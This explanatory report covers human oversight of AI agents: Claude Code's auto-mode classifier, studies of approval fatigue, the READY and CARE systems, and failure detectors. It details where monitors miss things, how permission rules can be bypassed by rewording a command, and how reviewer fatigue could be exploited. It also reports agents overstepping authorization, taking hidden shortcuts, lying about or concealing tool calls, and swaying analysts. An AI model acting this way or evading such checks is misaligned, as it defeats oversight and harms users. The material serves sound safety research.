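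Baek and colleagues also marked a safety check as "not applicable" if the agent never reached the risky step. For one agent, this applied to 2% of the checks in Singapore's version and 13% in Korea's. Counting those checks as passes would have made the agent look safer simply because it had done less work.

A developer could treat signs of simulation in a similar way. If an agent passes 300 tests but writes in 120 of them that it seems to be in a test, only the other 180 should count as evidence about live use. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate then rises from about 1% to 1.7%. Even that may be too low, because a model's written output doesn't show everything that influences its behavior.

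Limited live use can provide some of the missing evidence. Yue could have started with a batch of 50 real emails, allowed her agent only to archive, which is easy to undo, and checked each batch. Before allowing it to delete anything, she could have increased the batch size until the harness had to condense the conversation, then checked whether the agent still waited for her approval.

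## Claude Code's auto mode: deciding which actions a person must approve

Requiring approval for irreversible actions works only if someone reads the requests, and a programming agent can make hundreds of requests a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It originally asked for permission before most of these actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of the requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) put the figure at 97% in August. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, which would partly explain the high approval rate. But people who approve requests all day also tend to stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue.

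Many users had stopped answering approval prompts, and by the summer of 2026 a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March. It replaces most prompts with a check by a second language model, the classifier. Auto mode became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the usual starting mode on every plan.

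### Three routes for an action

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug in the online shop's website. Each action the agent takes follows one of three routes:

- A rule settles it. Anthropic lets tools that only read or search run freely, and the developer can add rules, such as one that always allows the command that runs the project's tests. Rules can also forbid an action or always require the developer's approval.
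- It edits a file inside the project folder. Such edits need no check, because developers normally keep a project under version control, which records changes so that they can undo them.
- It goes to the classifier. This covers nearly everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

Most actions never reach the classifier. Rules are fast, but they recognise a command by its wording, and an unexpected option added by the agent can make a familiar command destructive. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, even a narrow rule can let such an option through unchecked. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, such as one allowing any Python program, because a Python program can do almost anything. A developer can also suspend every rule that allows commands, but each command then involves a short wait.

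### The two-stage check

In the first stage, the classifier gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model reasons at length before making a final decision. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work. The first stage flagged 8.5% of them, and the second stage blocked 0.4% of all the actions.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue the classifier into a bad decision. It removed the results because a web page or file can contain planted instructions. As a result, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a job with a particular number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

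When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to do the task without trying to get around the block. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 ordinary actions to accumulate twenty blocks. If false blocks were independent, the chance that a given three consecutive actions would all be blocked would be about one in 16 million. In practice they cluster, usually because the classifier knows too little about the company's systems. For example, it may block every attempt to use an internal server that nobody has listed as trusted. Claude Code therefore brings in a person mainly when the agent keeps attempting something dangerous or works in an environment that nobody has described to the classifier.

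An agent working overnight may have nobody to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when the run reached either limit. Claude Code now skips the blocked action and lets the agent continue, so the developer may not learn about the blocks until the work is finished.

### Escalation by consequence and by novelty

Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge whether an action is harmful or irreversible, and whether the user authorized it. The classifier has to consider a command's effect as well as its wording, so if the agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the classifier judges the program. The default rules block actions such as mass deletion, disabling security logs and sending data to a service the user never mentioned.

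A user can authorize many of these actions, but only with a specific request. For example, a force-push replaces the shared copy of a project's history with the agent's version, which can erase colleagues' work. Telling the agent to "force-push this branch" authorizes this, but asking it to "clean up the repo" (the project's files and history) does not. Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier applies them. But a limit can be lost when the harness condenses a long conversation, as apparently happened to Yue's instruction. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that must never happen.

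The classifier doesn't judge whether an action resembles those the agent was tested on. A rule that escalates untested actions can therefore give the opposite answer. Suppose the agent's tests included many force-pushes but nothing involving embroidery patterns, which the shop sells as files:

| Action | Rule based on consequence and authorization | Rule based on novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Force-push after a request to "clean up the repo" | Block | Allow |
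| Save copies of the embroidery patterns in an old file format | Allow | Ask a person |
| Correct a spelling mistake on a web page | Allow | Allow |
| Delete customer records with a newly added database tool | Block | Ask a person |

The novelty rule allows the force-push because force-pushes are well tested, even though the developer never authorized this one. It interrupts her about the embroidery patterns for little benefit, since the worst likely outcome is a set of useless copies that she can delete. A programming agent constantly does harmless things that nobody tested, so a novelty rule would soon recreate the stream of prompts that people stopped reading.

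Consequences are hardest to predict, however, when an action is unfamiliar. Auto mode partly addresses this by blocking some commands whose effect is unclear. For example, if the agent tries to delete a folder identified only by a variable whose value the classifier can't see, the classifier blocks the command until the agent writes out the folder's full name. The classifier also treats a destination as outside the company unless the user has listed it. These rules are the closest auto mode comes to checking whether an action is unfamiliar, but they depend on what the classifier knows about the user's systems, not on what the agent was tested on.

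A rule based on the consequences of each action alone can also miss small errors with a common cause, such as 50 wrong $30 refunds in a month from an agent that misreads Spanish. A novelty rule would have sent the first of these refunds to a person, but staff would spend less time reading a sample of the Spanish conversations than approving every refund.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, written in part by staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, recommends the closest monitoring where the stakes are high, where an action is hard to reverse, and where the agent has broad "affordances", such as freedom to choose and combine tools or memory that lasts between sessions. It also leaves novelty off its list of main criteria, but the last criterion is related, since an agent with more freedom will more often do things that nobody tested. By these criteria, the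 shop's refund agent, with three fixed tools and a $100 limit, needs less monitoring than Claude Code, although payments are on the Partnership's list of irreversible actions. The criteria have no weights, so a company has to decide for itself how a trivial but irreversible action compares with a serious one that it can undo.

Programmers seem to use similar criteria when they answer prompts themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners' decisions depended on the action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, and how familiar they were with the agent and the environment in which it was running.

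### What the classifier missed in March

Anthropic also collected 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude Code tried to help by doing something dangerous that the user hadn't authorized. The two-stage check missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The first stage alone missed only 6.6%. So the second stage removed nearly all the false alarms but also let through about one in ten of the dangerous actions.

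In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. In one case, it took a request to clean up a set of proposed changes as permission for a force-push. In others, the user had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

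A company could have a person review the actions that the first stage flags and the second stage clears. Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. In 10,000 actions, the reviewer would read about 810 requests to find roughly one dangerous action that the second stage had cleared, and very few people would keep reading carefully through that many.

Anthropic called the 17% a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all prompts, and "arguably a regression" for anyone who had been reviewing every action carefully. The figures describe the March version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the default classifier is now Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic also had outside firms test auto mode against deliberate attacks, and strengthened the classifier as a result.

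### How well people spot a dangerous command

To test how well manual approval works, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers, who knew only that this was a coding study, used Claude Code in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, but the research company recorded whether the tester approved it.

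Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. When Anthropic gave the classifier the same commands, it blocked 937 (89%). From the published totals, it is possible to work out how far the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had acted as a second check behind the classifier, they would have caught only six more commands, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. They refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. A reviewer who saw only a few difficult cases might do better, but this study didn't test that.

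Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue therefore explains only part of why people approved these commands, because they approved about five out of six even early in a session.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Anthropic sells the product that performed better. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose and knew less about which files mattered. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, or may have reassured them that nothing in the environment could do real damage. The dangerous command was swapped in from outside and may have had nothing to do with the work in progress. Real overeager actions usually arise from the task and look plausible, which makes them harder for a person to spot. They are probably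 harder for the classifier too, since it is much less clear whether the user has agreed to them. Anthropic also didn't report how often the testers refused safe commands.

People can do better than 13.6% in other conditions. Yan's participants blocked about 60% of overreach when they approved every action, but they answered only 18 prompts about everyday matters. A command, by contrast, can be unreadable even to a programmer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the user approved a prompt that didn't explain what the command would do to the files. For example, a prompt might show only that the agent will run a program called setup.py, and not what the program contains.

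Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the tester study, but people chose which mode to use and may have chosen differently for risky work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often its systems flagged sessions in each mode. If, hypothetically, they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the overall rates would be about 0.06% and 0.07%, and auto mode's advantage would disappear. Another limitation is that a language model graded the sessions.

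The evidence is fairly strong that people who answer long streams of command prompts miss most of the dangerous commands. It is much weaker evidence about how well an expert reviews a few important changes to a system she knows well.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that escalating more actions can make an agent less safe, because each extra request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. The testers' results show roughly how large this effect could be. Suppose one policy escalates every action, so the reviewer has already seen more than 50 prompts when a dangerous one arrives, and catches it 5% of the time. Another policy escalates only actions that look harmful. It fails to escalate 10% of the dangerous ones, but the reviewer is fresh and catches 17% of the rest. The second policy stops about 15% of dangerous actions, three times as many as the first. Most dangerous actions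 still get through under both policies, so reducing the number of prompts isn't enough on its own.

### Reviewing plans and reviewing single actions

Claude Code can also write a plan before it changes anything. The user can approve the plan, edit it, or tell the agent to keep planning. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for single actions.

These figures measure different things. A developer may reject a plan because she wants a different design, and she should approve most single commands because most are safe. The 39% is good evidence that people read plans and form opinions about them, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in one. Anthropic didn't report a version of the tester study in which the dangerous command was part of a plan.

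Still, there are good reasons to expect better judgments about plans. A person reviews a plan once, and it shows in ordinary language what each step is for. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a person needs to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. In the shop example, someone who saw only the refund request, and not the earlier address change, would probably approve it.

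Salerno and colleagues recommend that software distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If a developer refuses a command that deletes a database table, the agent may look for another way to delete the table. She may have meant that the table should be kept, which is easier to say when reviewing a plan than when refusing a single command.

A plan is limited because the agent writes it before knowing what it will find. In Claude Code, approving a plan can also switch the session to auto mode, and the developer may then see no more approval requests until the work is done. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes Devin, a programming agent that asks for approval of its plan and again when its changes are ready to merge into the project. Checks can also happen partway through. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment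 in which 48 participants preferred this to confirming only at the end.

Reviewers of larger decisions can also lean on the agent's opinion. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 analysts used Claude Code to assess a fictional advice programme for farms. They made four choices of method, each between two reasonable options, and the researchers had secretly told the agent which option to argue for. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected without influence. Those who had already stated a preference changed their minds in 60% of cases if the agent disagreed, and in 6% if it agreed. Following the agent wasn't a mistake here, since both options were reasonable, but an agent that argues well for a bad plan might get it approved in the same way.

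### What a reviewer needs

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, argues that putting a person in the loop isn't enough for oversight. The person also needs to know what the agent can and can't do, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to step in before the damage is done. Passi and Singh find that developers tend to add pause buttons and approval prompts, which are relatively easy to build, and neglect the information that would make them useful. A person can also answer a clear question wrongly, as happened with the school bus in Austin.

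The main example comes from a biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then combined the averages, but it used one fly to stand for the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted error and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they read through the agent's work.

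Manual prompts and auto mode would probably both miss this error, because no single command was destructive or unauthorized. A rule that escalated unfamiliar methods might have caught it if someone had first listed the familiar ones. To catch errors of this kind, someone with the right expertise has to examine how the agent reached its result.

Passi and Singh also warn that people who formally approve an agent's work can become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. A tester who approved a dangerous command after 50 harmless ones would be an example. Passi and Singh want developers to make the agent's work easier to inspect, and employers to give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop it. They add that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because people become complacent. Their report is based on fieldwork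 and interviews, so it describes how oversight fails but doesn't measure how often.

Better information and the ability to undo actions could both make approval more useful. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests several approval systems, including auto mode, and for most of them it uses software that reverses a blocked command's changes. If software can reliably undo a deletion, fewer deletions need a person's approval beforehand, but it can't recall a confidential file that the agent has sent to someone else.

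Anthropic still advises developers to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers use), even though people in one study caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice is reasonable if the reviewer knows the system, has time to look, and gets few enough requests to take each one seriously, but Anthropic hasn't published a test of review under those conditions.

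A developer can leave auto mode on and add a rule that requires her approval before a particular action, such as sending code to the shared project. These rules match only the beginning of a command, so the agent can accidentally bypass the prompt by writing the same command slightly differently. For a more reliable check, Anthropic recommends a small program that inspects the full text of every command before it runs.

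## READY: choosing when to send an agent's work to human review

Claude Code's auto mode judges each action before it runs. For other kinds of work, a company can let the agent finish and then decide whether to accept the result or have a person check it. Researchers at Scale AI, which tests AI models and supplies data for training them, developed a method for this called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). It starts from the success rate a company needs and searches for the cheapest review rule that achieves it (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *READY or Not*).

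### Choosing a threshold from saved runs

READY's accept-or-escalate policy needs a signal available when the agent finishes, such as the confidence it states in its answer. The company accepts the work if the signal reaches a threshold, and otherwise a person reviews it.

The decision to send work to review comes after the agent has finished, so changing the threshold doesn't affect the agent's work. A developer can run the agent once on each test case, record its confidence and whether it was right, and then calculate the results for any threshold. Suppose the online shop has saved 1,000 refund decisions. The agent was at least 90% confident in 900 of them and got 882 of those right. It got 60 of the other 100 right. With a threshold of 90%, the shop would have sent those 100 to staff. It can try 80% or 95% on the same records without running the agent again.

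This replay doesn't work for a rule that interrupts an agent partway through, because the person's answer affects what the agent does next. When auto mode blocks a command, for example, Claude Code looks for another way to do the task. To test such a rule, a developer has to run the agent with the rule switched on.

### When review improves the result

The success rate of the agent and its reviewers together is

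overall success = A × r + (1 − A) × h,

where A is the autonomous share (the fraction of work accepted without review), r is the success rate of that accepted work, and h is the success rate of the reviewed work. For the shop, A = 0.9 and r = 0.98, so accepted work contributes 88.2 percentage points. The total depends on what happens to the other 10%:

| The other 10% of refunds | Share of them right | Overall success |
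|---|---|---|
| Good reviewers decide | 90% | 97.2% |
| Nobody reviews them, and the agent's decisions stand | 60% | 94.2% |
| Poor reviewers decide | 50% | 93.2% |

As with Waymo's remote assistants, reviewers help only if they beat the agent on the cases they see. The agent gets 60% of those cases right, compared with 94.2% of all cases. Reviewers who got 70% of the cases sent to them right would therefore raise overall success to 95.2%.

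The shop also can't assume that h stays the same when it moves the threshold. If it sends staff only the hardest cases, they will probably get a larger share of them wrong too.

### The clinical-audit trial

Chatrath and colleagues tried READY on audits of medical records, using a benchmark they had published as *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026). In one audit, the agent must determine whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It has to find the time of the scan and the blood tests before and after it, then apply the clinical definition. It answers yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate" (missing data or medical ambiguity), and gives its confidence as a percentage.

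Sixteen combinations of model and agent software attempted all 750 cases. The researchers split the cases at random into two halves, chose each system's threshold on the first half and tested it on the second. The target was 76% of audits correct. A threshold usually does slightly worse on new cases than on the ones used to choose it, so they required 81% on the first half. A system qualified only if the 95% lower bound on its success rate in the second half was at least 76%.

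No reviewers took part. Chatrath and colleagues simply assumed that people would get 90% of the cases sent to them right. Their main comparison is between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. Most of these figures come straight from the paper, and the rest follow from its counts:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right without review, first half | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Right without review, second half | 69.3% | 75.2% |
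| Second-half cases sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accepted answers that were right | 78.1% | 83.7% |
| Agent's answers that were right among cases sent to review | 55.8% | 55.0% |
| Overall success, if reviewers are right 90% of the time | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer success rate at which the system qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review than Sonnet 5 to meet the same target. Chatrath and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the systems' stated confidence. Given one right answer and one wrong one, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 60%, counting ties as half. That explanation is reasonable, but the systems may not have been equally accurate. The researchers picked this pair because the two nearly tied on the first half of the data, and Sonnet 5 did about six percentage points better on the second half.

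Fifteen of the 16 systems qualified. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only by sending every case to review, because it stated just five different levels of confidence and no threshold among them was good enough. GLM-5.2 was the one system that didn't qualify. It sent 10.9% of cases to review and reached 76.2% overall, but its lower bound was 72.5%. Even perfect reviewers couldn't have raised that bound to 76%, because they would have seen too few cases.

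The results depend heavily on the assumption that reviewers are right 90% of the time. Across 31 targets, the average share of work sent to review was 53%, but it rises to 76% if reviewers are right only 80% of the time. The assumption also caps overall success at 90%, because the work accepted without review was never that reliable. At a target of 85%, every system sent more than 90% of its cases to people. A hospital would therefore need to measure how well its clinicians do on these cases before relying on any of the thresholds.

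The share of work sent to review also depends on how success is defined. About 22% of runs contained a serious flaw in the agent's method, sometimes even when the answer was correct. Counting those runs as failures raises the average share sent to review from 53% to 70%.

### When one action is worth a review

A success rate counts a wrong $5 refund the same as a wrong $5,000 stock order. For a single action, a company can instead compare costs. Let p be the probability that the action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, m the share of wrong actions that the reviewer misses, and c the cost of a review.

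Without review, the expected loss is p × L. With review, the company pays c and still loses L if the action is wrong and the reviewer misses it, so the expected cost is c + p × m × L. Review is cheaper when

c + p × m × L < p × L,

which rearranges to

p × L × (1 − m) > c.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for software that reads invoices and similar documents.

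Suppose the shop's stock-ordering agent is about to place an order. A wrong order would cost $5,000, and a check takes $4 of staff time. If the reviewer misses 10% of wrong orders, the shop should escalate when p exceeds 4 / (5,000 × 0.9), or 0.09%, which is about one order in 1,100. If the reviewer misses 86%, roughly the share Anthropic's testers missed, the threshold rises to 4 / (5,000 × 0.14), or 0.57%, about one order in 175. Even a careless check can therefore be worthwhile when the loss is large. For a $40 refund, the thresholds are 11% and 71%, so a careless check would hardly ever be worth the $4.

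This rule ignores the cost of reviewers wrongly refusing good actions. When p is small, nearly every action a reviewer sees is good, so even occasional wrong refusals add up. Suppose the better reviewer also refuses 5% of correct orders, and each refusal costs $200 in lost sales. That adds almost $10 to the average cost of a review and raises the threshold from 0.09% to 0.31%.

Each review also delays everything else in the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) counts this extra delay on top of the reviewer's wages, and it can outweigh them when requests arrive together, as they did in the San Francisco blackout. At a company with 10,000 cases a month, Sonnet 5's 29.6% would mean 2,960 reviews.

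An agent could in principle apply the cost rule itself. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight language models decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan. They told the models how accurate a simple prediction rule was on similar cases and asked whether to act or escalate. Without instructions about costs, some models were as likely to act as to escalate when the prediction rule was about 54% accurate, while others still mostly escalated at 90%. After training on worked examples, one small model followed the cost rule almost perfectly, even on a type of decision it hadn't trained on. But when the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the model made up its own and its score fell from 100% to about 84%, so a model that has learned the arithmetic still needs a good estimate of p.

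### Why untested work needs its own trigger

A developer usually estimates p from test results, which cover only the kinds of work tested. Suppose the shop's agent gets 1% of English refunds wrong, and the shop uses that figure for every refund. For a $100 refund, a review that catches 90% of mistakes would save 90 cents on average and cost $4, so the shop skips the review. If the agent gets 20% of Spanish refunds wrong, reviewing a $100 Spanish refund would save $18 on average. The shop would still skip the review, and it couldn't tell from the calculation that the 1% figure was wrong for Spanish refunds.

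The agent's stated confidence is an alternative source for p, but only if it is calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defines this to mean that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. The cost rule needs calibration because it uses the confidence value itself, whereas READY's threshold requires only that right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones.

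Language models are often badly calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 and found them overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks. A good average can also hide large errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred from GPT-5-mini's choices that its average confidence was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. Yet its confidence was 38 percentage points too low on one group of loan decisions and 27 points too high on one group of content-moderation decisions. A developer can correct such errors only for the kinds of work it tested, because it has no results for other kinds.

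Conformal prediction is a statistical method for producing a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed frequency. Suppose an agent sorts complaints into late, broken or missing goods. The developer runs the model on a sample of complaints with known answers and sets a cutoff that about 90% of the right answers' scores pass. For each new complaint, the software keeps every answer whose score passes the cutoff. This set will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. If the set has exactly one answer, the agent acts on it. Otherwise, it asks a person.

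The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new cases are exchangeable, as if someone had shuffled them together and dealt them at random. It also holds only on average across cases, so if 5% of complaints are in Spanish, the method can be right 90% of the time overall and wrong on every Spanish complaint.

Recent experiments show how the guarantee can fail:

- Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, calibrated models that classify network traffic on one dataset and used them on another. The sets then never contained the right answer, even where the model's first choice was right 78% of the time. Nearly all the sets were empty, so the escalation rule would at least have sent almost everything to a person.
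- In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), the share of sets containing the right answer fell from 90% to 74%. The researchers had calibrated the model alone, then let it read wrong answers from other agents. The questions were unchanged.
- Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, found that the guarantee can fail when a developer changes only how the model runs, for example by storing its weights less precisely to save memory.

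READY has the same weakness, and testing on the second half of the cases couldn't reveal it. A random split makes the two halves alike, so the test checks whether a threshold did well only by chance, but not how it would perform on unfamiliar work. Chatrath and colleagues accept that a qualification applies only to the kinds of cases in the evaluation.

A company therefore needs a separate trigger for coverage gaps. One approach is to use an upper bound on p in the cost rule where the tests provide little evidence. With no Spanish tests, p could be as high as 1, so even a $30 refund should go to a person. If the reviewer misses 10% of mistakes, then under the 3/n rule the shop could stop reviewing $30 refunds after about 20 clean results and $5,000 stock orders after about 3,400. Many of these reviews will turn out to be unnecessary, but each one gives the shop a result it was missing, so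 the extra reviews are temporary for common kinds of request.

Ordinary code can apply such a trigger if someone has listed the kinds of work that need it. The READY trial offers some evidence that this can work about as well as using confidence alone. Chatrath and colleagues tested a policy of sending every "indeterminate" answer to review, whatever the agent's confidence, and then applying a confidence threshold to the rest. It sent an average of 49% of cases to review, compared with 53% for confidence alone, although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. The agents' indeterminate answers were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for yes and no answers. However, the researchers knew about this category in advance, and a company won't know all of its coverage gaps.

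### Measuring distance from tested cases

Novelty detection tries to find unfamiliar cases without a list of them. A language model represents text as thousands of numbers, and similar texts usually have similar numbers. A detector stores the typical values for tested cases and measures how far each new case is from them. The developer sets a cutoff that flags only a small share of ordinary cases, and any case beyond it goes to a person.

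In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding a distance detector to a safety classifier helps to catch new kinds of misbehaviour. They trained the classifier on about 85,000 conversations that left out seven kinds of failure, such as lying about a tool call. At a cutoff that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations, the classifier alone caught an average of 39% of the new failures. Adding the detector raised this to 45%.

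The combined system missed nearly all cases of some kinds of failure, which the average doesn't show. It caught 2.7% of cases in which an assistant pretended that a missing tool existed or that a failed call had worked, 8.5% of those in which the assistant concealed a tool call, and 1.8% of those with insecure code. A lie about a tool call may involve only a few words in an otherwise normal conversation, so an unfamiliar failure doesn't always make the conversation unusual enough for the detector to flag.

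The system also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. These would be false alarms for a safety monitor, but they are arguably correct for a coverage trigger, because nobody had tested the classifier in Swahili. After the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's examples, it flagged only 7.6%. The detector is therefore easy to correct, but this may be a drawback. Twenty tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 14%, so the detector can stop flagging a kind of request long before a company has tested enough requests of that kind to allow high-stakes actions.

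Distance can also help find failed runs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compared each step of a run with steps from successful runs, using the internal numbers of Llama 3.1, an older open model, as it worked on tasks from *τ-bench*. Each run was scored by its most unusual step. Given one failed run and one successful run, the detector gave the failed one the higher score 79% of the time. A similar comparison using only the text did so 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The better method requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have.

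Even the better detector produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. At a cutoff that flags 10% of successful runs, 25% of its alarms are real if the agent fails 5% of the time, and 6% are real if it fails 1% of the time. The 6% figure implies that the detector catches about 63% of failures. If the shop handles 10,000 requests and 100 go wrong, staff would review about 1,050 flagged requests, of which about 63 would be failures. If each review costs $4 and reviewers miss 10% of the failures they check, the reviews are worthwhile only if an average failure costs more than about $74.

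The cutoff depends on the cases used to set it, so a new kind of work can make the detector less reliable as well as the agent. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) set a text-similarity alarm so that it flagged none of 192 legitimate replies. On new legitimate tasks, the alarm flagged 8% of one model's replies and 36% of another's. Naagarajan and Streif likewise found that a detector needs new examples for each type of task and each agent. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about detecting agents that wrongly report success.

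### Reviewers with limited capacity

All of these triggers send work to the same people. *Oversight Has a Capacity* studies the effect on these reviewers, using 125 actions by a coding agent. Its author labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. The author deliberately included many ambiguous cases, such as installing a software package.

Three annotators, all language-model personas told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict, then labelled the same actions. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic one called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, so the figure mainly shows how much labels depend on tolerance for risk. People might agree more or less, but any real disagreement would be a problem for the cost rule, because a reviewer's miss rate depends on who decides which actions were wrong.

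The paper then simulates a reviewer who gets tired. The chance of catching a dangerous action on the nth request is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 requests, 60% by the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. A language model scores each action's risk, and the simulation tries different cutoffs for escalation:

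| Capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the agent escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything is worse in all three cases. An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. If the reviewer has a capacity of 25, they start to tire after about 25 reviews. A policy that escalates 88% of harmless actions sends them 44 of the first 50, and a malicious action escalated at that point has about a 40% chance of being approved. If the policy escalates only 26% of harmless actions, the attacker needs about 100 of them before the reviewer starts to tire.

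The paper simulates reviewers instead of studying real ones, and its main result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The simulated reviewer misses nothing when fresh, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the start. The simulated reviewer also works alone and never rests. Under the paper's formula, five reviewers with a capacity of 25 each could check all 125 actions and miss nothing, so a company could hire more reviewers instead of escalating less.

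A company with a fixed number of reviewers has to choose which cases they see. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using their detector to rank runs for review. A shop with time for 50 careful reviews a day could rank its cases by p × L, using the upper bound for p on untested work, and give staff the top 50. A fixed cutoff might instead send them 20 cases on a quiet day and 400 after a product recall. The shop still has to decide what to do with the cases below the top 50, and it should hold any that it can't undo for the next day's reviewers.

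## CARE: testing and widening a customer-service agent's range of work

An escalated case takes a reviewer's time, but it also records something the agent couldn't do alone. A company can use these records to improve the agent and send less work to staff later. Keeta, the international food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan, has a system that learns this way from failures in live conversations. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works and reports the results.

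Keeta's agent deals with missing items, cold food, late deliveries and refunds in Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Hong Kong and four Gulf states. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which Keeta wanted to replace with a cheaper model of its own. The researchers trained Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, on past conversations. The first version went live on 30 July 2026, and five updated versions had gone live by October. Each version shared live traffic with GPT-5.4.

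### From a failed conversation to a new version

An outside language model continuously inspects the new model's conversations. It closely examines the most suspicious ones. It also examines some that are borderline and some that look fine, because new kinds of failure might not look suspicious. An independent reviewer then checks each analysis against company policy.

A customer's unhappiness doesn't prove that the agent failed. In one Saudi case, a frustrated customer wanted a refund, and the agent showed an order from the wrong restaurant without mentioning the refund's status. This response was judged correct on inspection because the procedure required the agent to have the customer confirm the order first, and the order shown was only a suggestion.

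In another case, Keeta had charged a customer for an order that it never confirmed. The customer named the restaurant, but the agent looked up an order from a different restaurant, delivered three days earlier. The agent acknowledged the customer's correction but showed the old order again. The customer then clicked "confirm", and the agent passed the conversation to staff without checking the right order. The inspection confirmed this as a failure.

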